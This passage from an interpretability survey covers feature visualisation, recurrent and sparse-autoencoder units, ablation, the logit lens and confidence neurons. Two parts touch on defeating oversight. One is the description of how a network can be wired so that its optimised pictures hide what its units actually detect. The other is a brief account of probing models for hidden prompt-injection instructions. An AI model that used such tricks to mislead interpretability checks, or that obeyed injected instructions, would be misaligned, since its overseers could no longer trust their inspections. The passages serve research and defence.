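For h2, suppose the search starts from (0.9, 0.6) and the allowed length is √2, about 1.41. The gradient there is (1, 1), and adding half of it gives (1.4, 1.1). Shrinking this to the allowed length gives about (1.11, 0.87), and further rounds approach (1, 1), the input that h2 detects in the original task. The search would not have moved from (0, 0), because the gradient there is zero. Erhan and colleagues avoided this problem by maximising the pre-activation, which has no flat region of its own.

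For a unit in the first hidden layer, the input of a given length that activates it most is always the unit's own weights, scaled to that length. For units in deeper layers, gradient ascent can be used to search for such an input. Erhan and colleagues did this with networks trained on handwritten digits and on 12-by-12-pixel patches of photographs. They started from random pixels and, after each step, rescaled the picture to the average length of the training examples. Nine random starts mostly led to roughly the same pattern. The patterns for some third-layer units looked like digits, and those for others looked like corners.

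Surprisingly, the search settled on a single pattern, and the researchers suspected this was because the pictures were so simple. It no longer did so with patches of 20 by 20 pixels.

### Why the raw pictures look like noise

For images the size of ordinary photographs, plain activation maximisation produces fine, meaningless speckle that still activates the unit strongly. This happens partly because many tiny changes can add up to a large increase in activation without forming a recognisable object. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. If the gradient for each is 0.01 in size, changing every number by 0.01 in the direction that increases the activation raises it by about 15.

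Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, identify another cause of the speckle in the design of the networks. Many convolutional layers apply their filters only at every second position, and pooling layers merge neighbouring activations. Both create checkerboard patterns in the gradient, which build up in the picture. They say they do not fully understand the speckle, but they relate it to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a network makes mistakes.

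Regularisation adds constraints that favour more natural pictures. One can penalise differences between neighbouring pixels or blur the picture at each step, but both also weaken real edges. One can also shift, rotate or rescale the picture at random before each step, which strengthens only patterns that still activate the unit after such changes. The most realistic pictures come from searching only among images that a second network, trained on photographs, can generate. But then it is hard to know whether a detail comes from the unit or from the second network.

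Each such picture therefore depends on both the unit and the constraints. Olah and colleagues still saw an advantage over photographs, because optimisation can separate what causes a unit to fire from what merely accompanies the cause. Their examples also show why it helps to have both optimised pictures and photographs. The optimised picture for one unit of Inception V1 looked like the top of a dog's head, with two eyes. When they optimised several pictures at once, with a reward for differences between them, some had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responded to fur. The photographs that activated it were broadly consistent with this, and included one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

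### Whether the pictures help people predict a unit

If an optimised picture isolates what makes a unit fire, people who study the picture should be able to predict the unit's response to new photographs. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this on Inception V1. Participants saw nine reference pictures that activated a channel strongly and nine that activated it very weakly. They had to pick which of two new photographs activated it strongly. The references were either optimised pictures, made with the method of Olah and colleagues, or photographs from ImageNet.

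The ten participants in the main experiment were right 82% of the time with optimised pictures and 92% with photographs. Without reference images, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. In a second experiment, 23 people were right 72% of the time with optimised pictures and 91% with photographs, and experts on such networks did no better than lay people.

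The task was deliberately easy, since the two new photographs came from opposite extremes of the channel's range. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021) tests the claimed advantage more directly. People had to predict how covering part of a photograph would change a unit's activation. They were right 68% of the time with optimised pictures and 60% with no pictures. Simpler kinds of picture helped about as much as the optimised ones.

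Larger models did not make the task easier. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine models. The models ranged from Inception V1, with 6.8 million parameters, to a ConvNeXt model with 89 million, and their training sets ranged from about one million to 400 million images. With photographs as references, people scored around 80% for every model, and none of the newer models was easier to interpret than Inception V1.

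In the same study, the researchers made the task harder for two of the models by replacing the extreme photographs with ones nearer the middle of each unit's range, beginning at the 99th percentile of activation. Even this small change sharply reduced people's accuracy when the references were photographs, and reduced it nearly to chance when they were optimised pictures. People had learned mostly about a unit's most extreme responses from both kinds of reference.

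*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on the 80% itself. It repeated the test for two of the nine models, but replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of each unit's range, which contain little or no information about what the unit responds to. People should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32. They could still use the weakly activating references to rule out an answer, for example because the unit clearly did not respond to corn. When these baselines are subtracted, the transformer is more interpretable than ResNet-50, although its raw score was lower.

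This objection probably doesn't undermine Borowski and colleagues' result. In one of their conditions, participants saw a single strongly activating picture and no weakly activating ones, so they could not rule anything out in this way. They still did better with photographs, scoring 73% against about 65%.

Colin and colleagues replaced the two-way choice with tasks that participants could not solve by eliminating a wrong answer. Participants studied an optimised picture, nine photographs and maps of where the feature was active. They then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph, or described it in words. The features were sparse autoencoder entries rather than single units. On a scale where 50 is chance, people scored 86 for a transformer trained on labelled images and 71 for DINOv2, a model of the same size class trained without labels. People were nevertheless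 most confident in their written descriptions of DINOv2's features.

Models whose features were active in small, well-defined regions were easier to interpret. This correlation comes from only six models, and Zimmermann and colleagues had found no reliable relationship of this kind across individual units, so it needs further testing.

### Pictures unrelated to a unit's normal behaviour

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone with access to a network can make its units produce almost any optimised picture. They began with two units in Inception V1, F, which responds to feathers, and D, which responds to doughnuts. They then trained a small classifier, E, that outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for the artificial pictures that arise during activation maximisation. With a large constant k, three more units complete the trick:

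B = max(0, D − k·E)

C = max(0, F − k·(1 − E))

A = B + C

On a photograph, E is 1, so the large constant forces B to zero and A equals F. During activation maximisation, E is 0, so C is forced to zero and A equals D. Unit A therefore responds to feathers in every photograph, but its optimised picture shows a doughnut. When Geirhos and colleagues applied this to the whole last layer, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A different method made the optimised pictures for all 512 units of a ResNet-50 layer nearly identical, with no change in accuracy.

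Few networks will contain such a circuit, so the researchers also checked an unmodified Inception V1. They optimised pictures for its output classes and compared the activations in each layer with those from photographs. In the first two thirds of the layers, the activations from a picture optimised for a class were about as similar to those from photographs of that class as the activations from photographs of other classes were. The similarity rose only in the last third. Optimised pictures therefore activate the output unit largely by a different route through the network than photographs do. The check covered only output units and one visualisation method, and it would be worth repeating for hidden units.

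The paper also proves that knowing where a function reaches its highest and lowest values is in general not enough to predict its value anywhere else. For example, for inputs between 0 and 1, network A's h2 has its maximum of 1 at (1, 1) and a minimum of 0 at (0, 0), and so does a unit that averages x1 and x2. But at (0.7, 0.7), h2 outputs 0.4 while the averaging unit outputs 0.7. The theorem applies to neural networks and even to much simpler classes of function.

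This means that optimised pictures can't be guaranteed to be reliable, but they can still be useful. People scored 82% with them, which would be impossible if the pictures were usually unrelated to the units. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using the pictures to form hypotheses but not to confirm them, and always together with other evidence.

### Newer visualisations

Several recent methods no longer maximize a unit's activation. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) starts from real image patches that strongly activate a unit and records the activations they cause in earlier layers. It then adjusts an artificial image until that image produces a similar distribution of activations. It weights each activation by its relevance to the unit, to leave out incidental features such as the grass around a bird's beak.

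VITAL's pictures are much easier to recognise. CLIP, a separate model, correctly classified 67% of VITAL's pictures of ResNet-50's output classes, against 13% for MACO, a leading earlier method. In a study, 58 people also rated VITAL's pictures higher and described them more accurately. For hidden units, though, they rated how well each picture matched the patches that activate the unit, and VITAL builds its pictures from the statistics of such patches. Its higher ratings there show that the pictures summarise the patches well, but don't show that they reveal anything the patches leave out.

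MACO did well in a test of how accurately people could predict a unit's activation. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which 174 people saw two copies of a photograph with different parts covered, and had to choose the one that would activate a unit more. Their accuracy varied significantly with the visualisation they had studied and with which of three networks the unit came from.

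The problem of constraints remains open. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that hand-made constraints may add biases, and that methods that search for a text prompt for an image generator lose information. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) extends activation maximisation to features inside image generators themselves.

Text poses a different difficulty because a token such as "dog" cannot be changed by a small amount. One can still compute the gradient with respect to the list of numbers that represents a token, use it to guess which replacement tokens would raise the activation, and run the model on those candidates to check. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (2024) describes a search for prompts that activate a neuron strongly while remaining fairly natural text. In 60 runs on one neuron of the language model Pythia-12B, the strongest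 prompts contained phrases such as "for example", the Spanish "ejemplo" and misspellings such as "exmaple". Some of these would be very unlikely to turn up in a dataset search. *ADAPT* (2026) later developed the approach for sparse autoencoder entries in Gemma 2 and evaluates the results against each entry's activations on real text.

Only the Pythia neuron's activations above 5 came mainly from phrases about examples. Many other prompts produced activations up to 5, so "detects phrases about examples" describes only the top of the neuron's range.

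## Response over time: units that remember, count and track context

Some networks receive their input in order, for example one character of a text at a time. A hidden unit then has a new activation at every step, and this sequence of values is its trajectory. A single value from the trajectory can be ambiguous even to someone who knows the unit's formula. Take a unit that keeps 90% of its previous activation and adds the current input:

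h_t = 0.9·h_(t−1) + x_t

Here t is the step number. Engineers call this a leaky unit because its stored value gradually drains away. Two quite different histories could have produced an activation of about 0.35 at step 10.

| Input received | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 5 | Step 10 | Step 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at step 0, nothing since | 1 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| 0.35 at step 10, nothing before | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.31 |

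From step 10 onwards the two trajectories are the same, so a later layer that receives only this unit's activation cannot distinguish the histories either. An interpreter can, by working out how much each past input contributes. The measure for this is the response to a single past input, which is the input gradient from the previous section with a time attached:

∂a_t/∂x_s = the rate at which the activation at step t changes with the input at step s

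The leaky unit's sensitivity at step t to the input at step s is 0.9^(t−s), which is 1 for the current input and about 0.35 for an input ten steps back. Multiplying each input by this sensitivity gives its contribution. In the first history, the input at step 0 contributes 1 × 0.35, and in the second, the input at step 10 contributes 0.35 × 1. A unit with no memory has zero sensitivity to every earlier input. Most real units are nonlinear, so their sensitivity to one input also depends on the other inputs, and a saturated unit can show little sensitivity to an input that mattered.

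### Networks that receive their own past

Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, gave a network memory by copying its hidden activations at each step and feeding them back in with the next input. Networks with such loops are called recurrent. In one task, the network had to predict the next bit in a stream where every third bit was the exclusive or of the two before it. After 600 passes through 3,000 bits, its error was low at every third bit, the only predictable one.

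One of the two hidden units in Elman's network was highly active when successive inputs were the same, and the other when they alternated. Neither network A nor network B has a unit that detects "the same as before". Recording the activations for a single 1 would not have revealed what Elman's units did, because their response to a 1 depends on what came before it.

Elman also trained a larger network to predict the next word in simple sentences. The codes for the 29 words contained no information about grammar or meaning. When he averaged the hidden activations for each word over all its contexts, the averages fell into groups such as verbs, animals and breakable things. He reported a colleague's warning that this grouping might partly be an artefact, because a word's hidden pattern depends heavily on the words before it, and words of the same kind tend to follow the same words.

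### Cells for quotation marks and line length

The leaky unit always forgets at the same rate. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, instead computes at each step how much to keep. Each of its units has a stored value C, called the cell, and three gates between 0 and 1:

C_t = f_t·C_(t−1) + i_t·(new value)

h_t = o_t·tanh(C_t)

The forget gate f sets how much of the old value stays, the input gate i sets how much of the new value enters, and the output gate o sets how much of the cell's value the rest of the network receives. The function tanh squeezes the cell's value into the range from −1 to 1. With f fixed at 0.9 and i at 1, the cell is the leaky unit again. If the gates stay constant, a stored value is multiplied by f at every step. After 100 steps, a forget gate of 0.9 leaves less than 0.01% of the value, while one of 0.999 leaves about 90%.

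Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character of *War and Peace* and of the Linux source code. They coloured the text by the value of individual cells and found several that were easy to interpret. One started high at the start of each line and slowly fell until the next line break, so its value gave the position in the line. Others were on inside quotation marks or code comments, and one grew stronger as the code became more deeply indented.

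The quotation cell stayed on through a quotation of about 230 characters, although training backpropagated errors through only 100 characters. Karpathy and colleagues suppose that the cell developed on shorter quotations and then generalised to longer ones. They also report cells whose forget gates were above 0.9 almost all the time, and call them nearly perfect integrators. This is weaker evidence of long memory than the quotation cell's behaviour, because a cell with its forget gate at 0.9 would lose practically everything it stored over 230 characters.

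These are selected examples. In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal How Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) argue that inspecting single cells rarely supports definite or quantitative conclusions and becomes less useful as networks grow. Two later discoveries included quantitative results.

### The sentiment unit

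Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon product reviews. Its only task was to predict the next byte, which for English text is the next character. They then trained a simple classifier, with a penalty that favoured using few units, to judge from the units whether a review was positive. They noticed that the classifier relied mostly on one unit.

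A threshold on that unit's final value classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly. A classifier using all 4,096 units reached 92.88%, so the other 4,095 added little. The unit's value also rose and fell within a review as the writer praised one thing and complained about another.

The final value is only one point on this trajectory and can misrepresent a long text. Radford and colleagues found that their classifier did relatively worse on whole documents than on sentences, and suspected that the network gave most weight to the last few sentences. If so, a review that praises a film for a page and ends with a complaint about the cinema could get the wrong label, even if the unit responded correctly at every step.

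The unit also affects what the network writes. When the researchers fixed its value at 1, the network generated favourable reviews, and at −1 it generated unfavourable ones. OpenAI's own account of the work, *unsupervised sentiment neuron*, describes this as a direct dial for sentiment, though some of the unfavourable reviews contained cheerful sentences such as "Great little item."

### Units that hold singular and plural

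In "the boy near the cars greets the guy", the verb has to agree with "boy", not the nearer noun "cars". A network that reads word by word must keep track of whether the subject is singular or plural while it reads another noun. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, looked for the units responsible in an LSTM with 1,300 hidden units. They ablated each unit in turn by setting it to zero, and checked how often the network still preferred the right form of the verb.

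Only two units had a large and consistent effect on the hard sentences. Ablating unit 988 lowered accuracy only when the subject was singular, and ablating unit 776 only when it was plural. The table gives accuracy as a percentage, and chance is 50%.

| Start of the sentence | Intact network | Without 988 (singular) | Without 776 (plural) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy… | 100 | little change | little change |
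| The boy near the cars… | 87.2 | 54.2 | little change |
| The boys near the car… | 92.0 | little change | 48.0 |
| The boys near the cars… | 99.0 | little change | 78.3 |
| Sentences from real text | 93.9 | little change | 75.3 |

The units use their gates to retain the subject's number. At a singular subject, unit 988 clears its cell and opens its input gate. The input gate then closes after a small delay, and the forget gate stays near 1, so "cars" cannot overwrite the stored value. Unit 776 does the same for plural subjects. The activity of a third unit, 1150, rises from the subject to the main verb and then drops abruptly. This unit has exceptionally strong connections to both number units, positive to their forget gates and negative to their input gates. While it is active, it therefore pushes both units towards keeping their stored values and blocking new ones.

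Ten other units also encoded number, but only that of the most recent noun. While the network is reading "boy", such a unit indicates a singular subject as well as unit 988 does. When the network reaches "cars", the short-range unit switches to plural, while unit 988 continues to encode singular. Telling the two apart therefore requires following their activations past the subject. When the researchers ablated all ten short-range units, the network did worse on the easy sentences, where ablating either long-range unit had made little difference.

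### What changes in a transformer

For a neuron in a transformer, "over time" means over token positions. The neuron has no cell to store a value, and earlier text can affect it only through attention in the same or earlier layers. Its activation at one token can affect later layers at later tokens, but it can't affect the same neuron at the next token unless the model is generating text and taking its own output as new input.

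A transformer computes a neuron's activation afresh at every token, even though a steady activation over a whole paragraph can look like an LSTM cell holding a value. Resetting the LSTM's unit 988 once, halfway between subject and verb, would erase the stored grammatical number. Switching off a transformer neuron at one token would not change its activation at the next token if the text stayed the same. The response to a past input can still be measured in a transformer, with x_s as the list of numbers that represents the token at position s, but the influence travels through attention.

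Many neurons stay active through a particular kind of text. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes such "context neurons" for French, the programming language Go and US patent documents. Many programming languages have the keyword "return", but the Go neuron was active on it only in Go code, so its activation must depend on the surrounding text and not just the token.

Ablating these neurons made the model much worse at predicting text of the matching kind but hardly affected its predictions on other text. The labels fit only approximately, since the French neuron also fired on French names in other languages and many of the code neurons did not fire inside comments.

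Language neurons are easy to miss if one counts only positive activations. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares the full range of a neuron's values in seven languages. It measures the gate's output, Swish(g), before the second sum multiplies it, and calculates how much the distributions for two languages overlap:

overlap = area that the two distributions share

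An overlap of 1 means the distributions are identical, and an overlap of 0 means they are completely separate. In Llama 3.1 8B, measuring the overlap revealed neurons whose values for English were distinctive but negative. Replacing the English neurons' values with their averages for the other languages raised the model's prediction error on English Wikipedia text by 1.47. Doing the same to the neurons that two older methods had assigned to English had no measurable effect.

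For Chinese, by contrast, altering the language-specific neurons raised the error by only 0.01, while altering 232 neurons shared by Chinese and Japanese raised it by 1.24. "Detects Chinese" would therefore be too narrow a description of most of the neurons that matter for Chinese. The method pools all tokens regardless of order, so it cannot distinguish a neuron that stays active throughout a Chinese passage from one that activates only at certain characters.

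### Building time into the analysis

A standard sparse autoencoder also ignores order. It rewrites the activations at each token separately, as if the tokens were unrelated. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, showed how far this is from the truth. The activations at the 500 preceding tokens could account for up to 80% of the variation in the activations at the current one. Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits the activations at each token into two parts:

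activations = predictable part + novel part

An attention step predicts part of each activation from earlier tokens, and a sparse autoencoder describes the rest, the novel part. To test this split, Lubana and colleagues separated a language model's activations into slowly and quickly changing components. On a similarity scale where 1 means the same structure, the predictable part scored 0.75 with the slow component and 0.18 with the fast one. The novel part showed the reverse pattern. Standard sparse autoencoders also resembled the fast component (0.54) more than the slow one (0.35 to 0.37).

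Some of this follows from the design, since a blend of earlier tokens is bound to change slowly, but the results on meaning are more interesting. In 50 short stories with clear breaks between events, the predictable parts were much more alike within an event than across events. In sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is unexpectedly the verb, the predictable part grouped the words according to the correct reading, while standard autoencoders grouped them according to the misleading one.

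In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) rewarded a fifth of the dictionary entries for having similar activations on neighbouring tokens and gave the rest no such reward. The rewarded entries came to reflect a passage's topic, while the others mostly reflected its grammar. However, *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) points out that entries for concepts often fire at scattered positions, so it trains its dictionary on the average over a whole span.

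Both Temporal Feature Analysis and the method of Bhalla and colleagues decide in advance which part of the description should be slow. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, let training decide, by making every dictionary entry a leaky unit with its own rate λ:

h_t = λ·h_(t−1) + (1 − λ)·a_t

Here a_t is the entry's activation at the current token. Most entries learned a small λ and so responded mainly to the current token, often to particular letters or word parts. A few learned a large λ and so changed slowly. In a test that joined exam questions from different subjects end to end, the slowest entries identified the current subject almost as well as entries chosen using the subject labels. Descriptions based on top examples fitted the slow entries less well than the fast ones, as expected if the slow entries' meaning is spread over many tokens.

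Luo and colleagues also tried the method on prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in text that an AI agent reads. They trained a classifier at the end of the suspicious text and tested it up to 350 tokens later. The fast entries and the standard autoencoders worked best at first and then fell towards chance, while the slow entries kept more of the signal.

Some of that memory comes from the method rather than the language model. An entry near the maximum λ of 0.999 still has about 70% of its value after 350 tokens, whatever the model does in the meantime. Luo and colleagues got better evidence about the model from a second experiment, in which they pushed the model's activations along the slow entries' directions just before it judged whether there had been an injection. Pushing along these directions changed its answer more than pushing along the others they tried.

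### Networks that communicate in spikes

In a spiking network, a unit sends a brief pulse or nothing at each step. A common kind of spiking unit keeps a leaky running total of its inputs and fires when the total crosses a threshold, so the timing of both its inputs and its own spikes matters. *Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026) studies an image classifier of this kind, which processes each picture in four steps. For each unit, the researchers found the group of units in the previous layer whose spikes coincided with its own more often than expected by chance.

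The unit was more likely to fire when more of the group fired together, and this probability followed a ReLU-shaped curve. The group's activity reliably indicated the picture's class only when many members fired at the same step, which was rare. Averaging each unit's spikes over time would hide these moments. The result is correlational, and some relationship between each group and its unit was guaranteed because the researchers chose the group for its correlation with the unit. The researchers left experiments that interfere with the groups to later work.

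### Change over training

In all these cases the weights stay fixed and only the input changes. During training the weights also change, so a unit can come to detect something different. Its activation for the same sentence may then differ between two checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training.

Comparing checkpoints is harder for dictionary entries than for neurons, because separately trained dictionaries number their entries differently and don't learn all the same ones. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) therefore trains one dictionary on several checkpoints to find which entries emerge, persist or vanish. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) uses the same idea and lets an entry's direction and the tokens that activate it change while its number stays the same.

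Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, tracked neurons in Pythia 70M, a small language model, during training. At each checkpoint they tested how well single neurons separated German from English text, using the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity and is 1 for a perfect detector. At some point in training, 229 neurons scored at least 0.85. Most became German detectors around checkpoint 10 but were no longer good ones by checkpoint 15. For most of them, ablation had no noticeable effect on the model's predictions.

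Neuron 669 in layer 3 was an exception. It was a good detector of German long before the model depended on it. Its score reached 0.9 by checkpoint 13 and 0.97 by checkpoint 30, but at checkpoint 20, holding the neuron at its average value for English raised the model's prediction error on German by only 0.4%. By checkpoint 100, the same intervention raised the error by more than 10%.

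## The effect of a unit on later layers

A unit's activation, its gradient and its response over time all describe how the input affects the unit. On a rival view, a unit's behaviour also includes how its activation affects later layers, and an interpreter who ignores this effect can misidentify the unit's function.

In the classic example, *Network Model of Shape-from-Shading* (1988), Sidney Lehky and Terrence Sejnowski trained a network with 27 hidden units to estimate the curvature of a surface from a shaded picture of it. They mapped the patterns of light and dark that each hidden unit responded to, and found units very like the cells in the visual cortex that physiologists commonly call edge detectors and bar detectors. But the network used these units to estimate the curvature of smoothly shaded surfaces, not to find edges or bars.

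Lehky and Sejnowski argued that identifying a unit's function also requires looking at its connections to the next stage of processing, which they called its projective field. They had an advantage over a physiologist because they had set the task themselves and could read every weight. Their model shows that a cell's preference for bars is poor evidence against the idea that cells in the cortex compute curvature, though it does not show that they do.

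### Removing a unit from network A

In network A, the output is y = h1 − 2·h2. The hidden unit h2 fires when both inputs are on, and it cancels the output. The simplest way to see this is ablation, which means replacing a unit's activation with a fixed value and running the rest of the network as usual. The fixed value is normally zero or the unit's average activation, which for h2 is 0.25 over the four inputs. The table also shows the effect of doubling the activation.

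| Input (x1, x2) | y, intact | y with h2 at 0 | y with h2 at 0.25 | y with h2 doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | −2 |

Setting h2 to zero changes only the output for (1, 1), from 0 to 2. Setting h2 to its average changes all four outputs, including the three for which h2 was originally zero. Both choices are valid, but using zero compares the network with one in which h2 never fires, while using the average compares it with one in which h2 carries no information about the input.

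Patching replaces a unit's activation with the one it has on a different input. If we run network A on (1, 1) but give h2 its activation from (0, 1), which is 0, the output is again 2. If we patch h1 instead, it becomes 1 while h2 stays at 1, and the output is −1. No input can produce that pair of activations, since h2 is always 0 when h1 is 1. Interventions in general risk giving later layers activations unlike any they received in training, and the layers' response may then be poor evidence of how the network normally works.

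Doubling h2 is an example of steering. To steer a unit, one scales its activation, fixes it at a chosen value, or adds a multiple of the unit's output vector, then checks whether the network's output changes in the expected direction. Radford and colleagues steered their sentiment unit by fixing its value.

A gradient can estimate such effects without an intervention. This is the gradient of the output with respect to the unit, ∂y/∂a, and not the input gradient. For h2 it is −2 on every input. Multiplying it by the activation gives

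activation × ∂y/∂a = 1 × (−2) = −2 at (1, 1)

and zero for the other three inputs. This is exactly what h2 contributes to each output. The match is exact because the output unit only adds and subtracts. In a deep network the product is an approximation, which can be poor if later units saturate or switch off.

Ablation can also miss a unit that the network uses. If network A had a third hidden unit, h3, identical to h2, and its output were h1 − 2·max(h2, h3), ablating either h2 or h3 alone would not change the output, because the other would take its place. An interpreter who tested the units one at a time would conclude that the network uses neither. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result in language models, where a later layer often partly made up for the ablation of a single attention layer. A large effect is therefore good evidence that the network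 uses a unit, while a small effect is much weaker evidence that it does not.

### Reading an output vector as words

At the end of a language model, a last matrix, the unembedding, turns the residual stream into one score (logit) per token. It does so by multiplying the stream by a separate list of numbers for each token. An interpreter can apply the same step directly to one neuron's output vector v:

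score of token t = u_t · v

where u_t is the list belonging to token t. Sorting the vocabulary by this score gives the tokens that the neuron promotes, at the top, and those it suppresses, at the bottom. If the neuron's activation is negative, the two ends change places. Interpreters call the method the logit lens. The pseudonymous writer mischief (2026), in *the logit lens zoo*, loosely defines a lens as anything that turns a model's activations into output that people can more or less interpret, usually a set of scores for tokens.

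These lists let us compare what activates a neuron with what it promotes. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2021) did this for a 16-layer language model in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They checked whether the word that followed the text that most activated each neuron was also the top word on the neuron's list. The two words almost never matched in the first ten layers, but the match rate rose to about 3.5% in the layers above, compared with 0.0004% for a random word. Requiring an exact match on one word is a strict test, but the results still show a clear connection in the later layers between what activates a neuron and what it promotes. The low rate in the early layers could mean that those neurons do something other than promote words, or that the logit lens fails there because it leaves out everything that later layers do to the vector.

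### Whether selective units matter more

If selectivity for a concept indicates that a unit is important, ablating selective units should reduce accuracy more than ablating less selective ones. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) tested this in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*. They used a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for small photographs in ten classes, and a 50-layer one for the thousand classes of ImageNet. They measured each unit's selectivity for its preferred class with the formula that Gale and colleagues call CCMAS, then set units to zero and recorded the loss of accuracy.

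One paper found little or no relationship between how selectively a unit responds to particular classes and how important that unit is to the network. The paper suggests that networks may not need selective units to perform well, which would make the field's interest in units that look like cat detectors a mistake.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues replied the same year in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They confirmed that a unit's selectivity poorly predicts how much overall accuracy falls when the unit is ablated. But they also found that ablating a single unit could significantly reduce accuracy on individual classes, and that selectivity, along with other properties of the unit, predicted this loss well. Overall accuracy conceals the loss because each class contributes little to it. Suppose a network sorts pictures into 365 equally common classes, and removing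 one unit makes it fail on every picture of one class without affecting the others. Its overall accuracy then falls by at most 1/365, or about 0.27 percentage points.

Bau and colleagues measured this effect in a 2020 study of a VGG-16 network trained on 365 kinds of scene. For the class "ski resort", they ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one reduced the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes. The four most important units matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing these four lowered the accuracy for ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing gives 50%. The researchers then tested removing the 20 most important units and, separately, removing the other 492.

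| Units left in the layer | Ski resort or not (chance 50%) | All 365 scenes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All except the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The drop to 53.5% is partly expected, because the researchers chose the 20 units for their effect on this class. But that choice did not guarantee that the other scenes would be affected so little, or that the result would be good with only 20 units left. The pattern was similar for other classes.

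None of the four top units was a ski resort detector. A snow unit presumably also fires on igloos and ski slopes, so it may be only modestly selective for any one class even though it is highly selective for snow. Bau and colleagues found that the units that best matched a visual concept tended to be important to many classes, and that units important to one class or none matched concepts less well. Morcos and colleagues may have found no relationship between selectivity and importance partly because they measured selectivity for the network's output classes, when it can be useful for a hidden layer to detect something else.

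In *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) trained networks with an added penalty on class selectivity. In one network, the penalty raised test accuracy by over 2%. In another, it reduced selectivity by a factor of 2.5 with no loss of accuracy. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every case. These results further support Morcos's position and are strong evidence that a network can do without class-selective units. But an ordinary network, trained without the penalty, may still use the ones it has, and the ablations show that VGG-16 uses its snow unit.

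### Neurons that change how confident a model is

Some neurons have effects that can't be predicted from the inputs that activate them. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied two such groups in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. The first group, the entropy neurons, puzzled researchers because they have unusually large output weights but barely promote or suppress any particular token. Entropy measures how evenly a prediction is spread over the possible next tokens, so it is high when confidence is low.

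The trick depends on the final step before the unembedding, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size. For example, in a stream with only two entries, one token's score might be four times the first entry after rescaling, while the score of its only rival is always zero. The second entry then has no direct effect on either score.

| | Stream | Length | After rescaling | Scores | Probability of the first token |
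|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron silent | (3, 0) | 3 | (1, 0) | 4 and 0 | 98% |
| Neuron adds (0, 4) | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) | 2.4 and 0 | 92% |

If a neuron writes only to an entry of the residual stream that no token's score uses directly, it can still affect the output. Its write makes the stream vector longer, so the rescaling step divides every entry by a larger number. The token scores move closer together, and the model gives the same answer a lower probability.

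To test this account, Stolfo and colleagues ablated each neuron twice, once letting the rescaling adjust and once holding it at its original value. For entropy neurons, holding the rescaling fixed removed much of the effect of ablation, as the account predicts. They found such neurons in several families of models with up to 7 billion parameters. The neurons matter, for example, in repeated text, where a model can become very confident that it should continue copying. Entropy neurons reduce that confidence, which limits the error when the text suddenly departs from the original.

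The second group, the token frequency neurons, shifts the model's prediction towards or away from the overall frequency of each token. When the context doesn't help predict the next token, the best prediction follows these frequencies, and these neurons help the model produce it.

An interpreter given the top examples for an entropy neuron might see some repeated passages and label the neuron "repetition". That label might predict the neuron's activation quite well, but it would not indicate that the neuron makes the model's predictions less confident. The logit lens would not reveal this effect either, because it would list tokens with scores close to zero, so the intervention is needed to see it.

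### Descriptions written from the output side

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) asked whether descriptions of a feature (a single unit or a learned direction) written only from the inputs that activate it also predict how it affects the model's output. They compared this usual method with two alternatives. One gives the describing model the top tokens from the feature's output vector, as in the logit lens. The other amplifies the feature while the studied model reads some text, and lists the tokens whose scores rise most.

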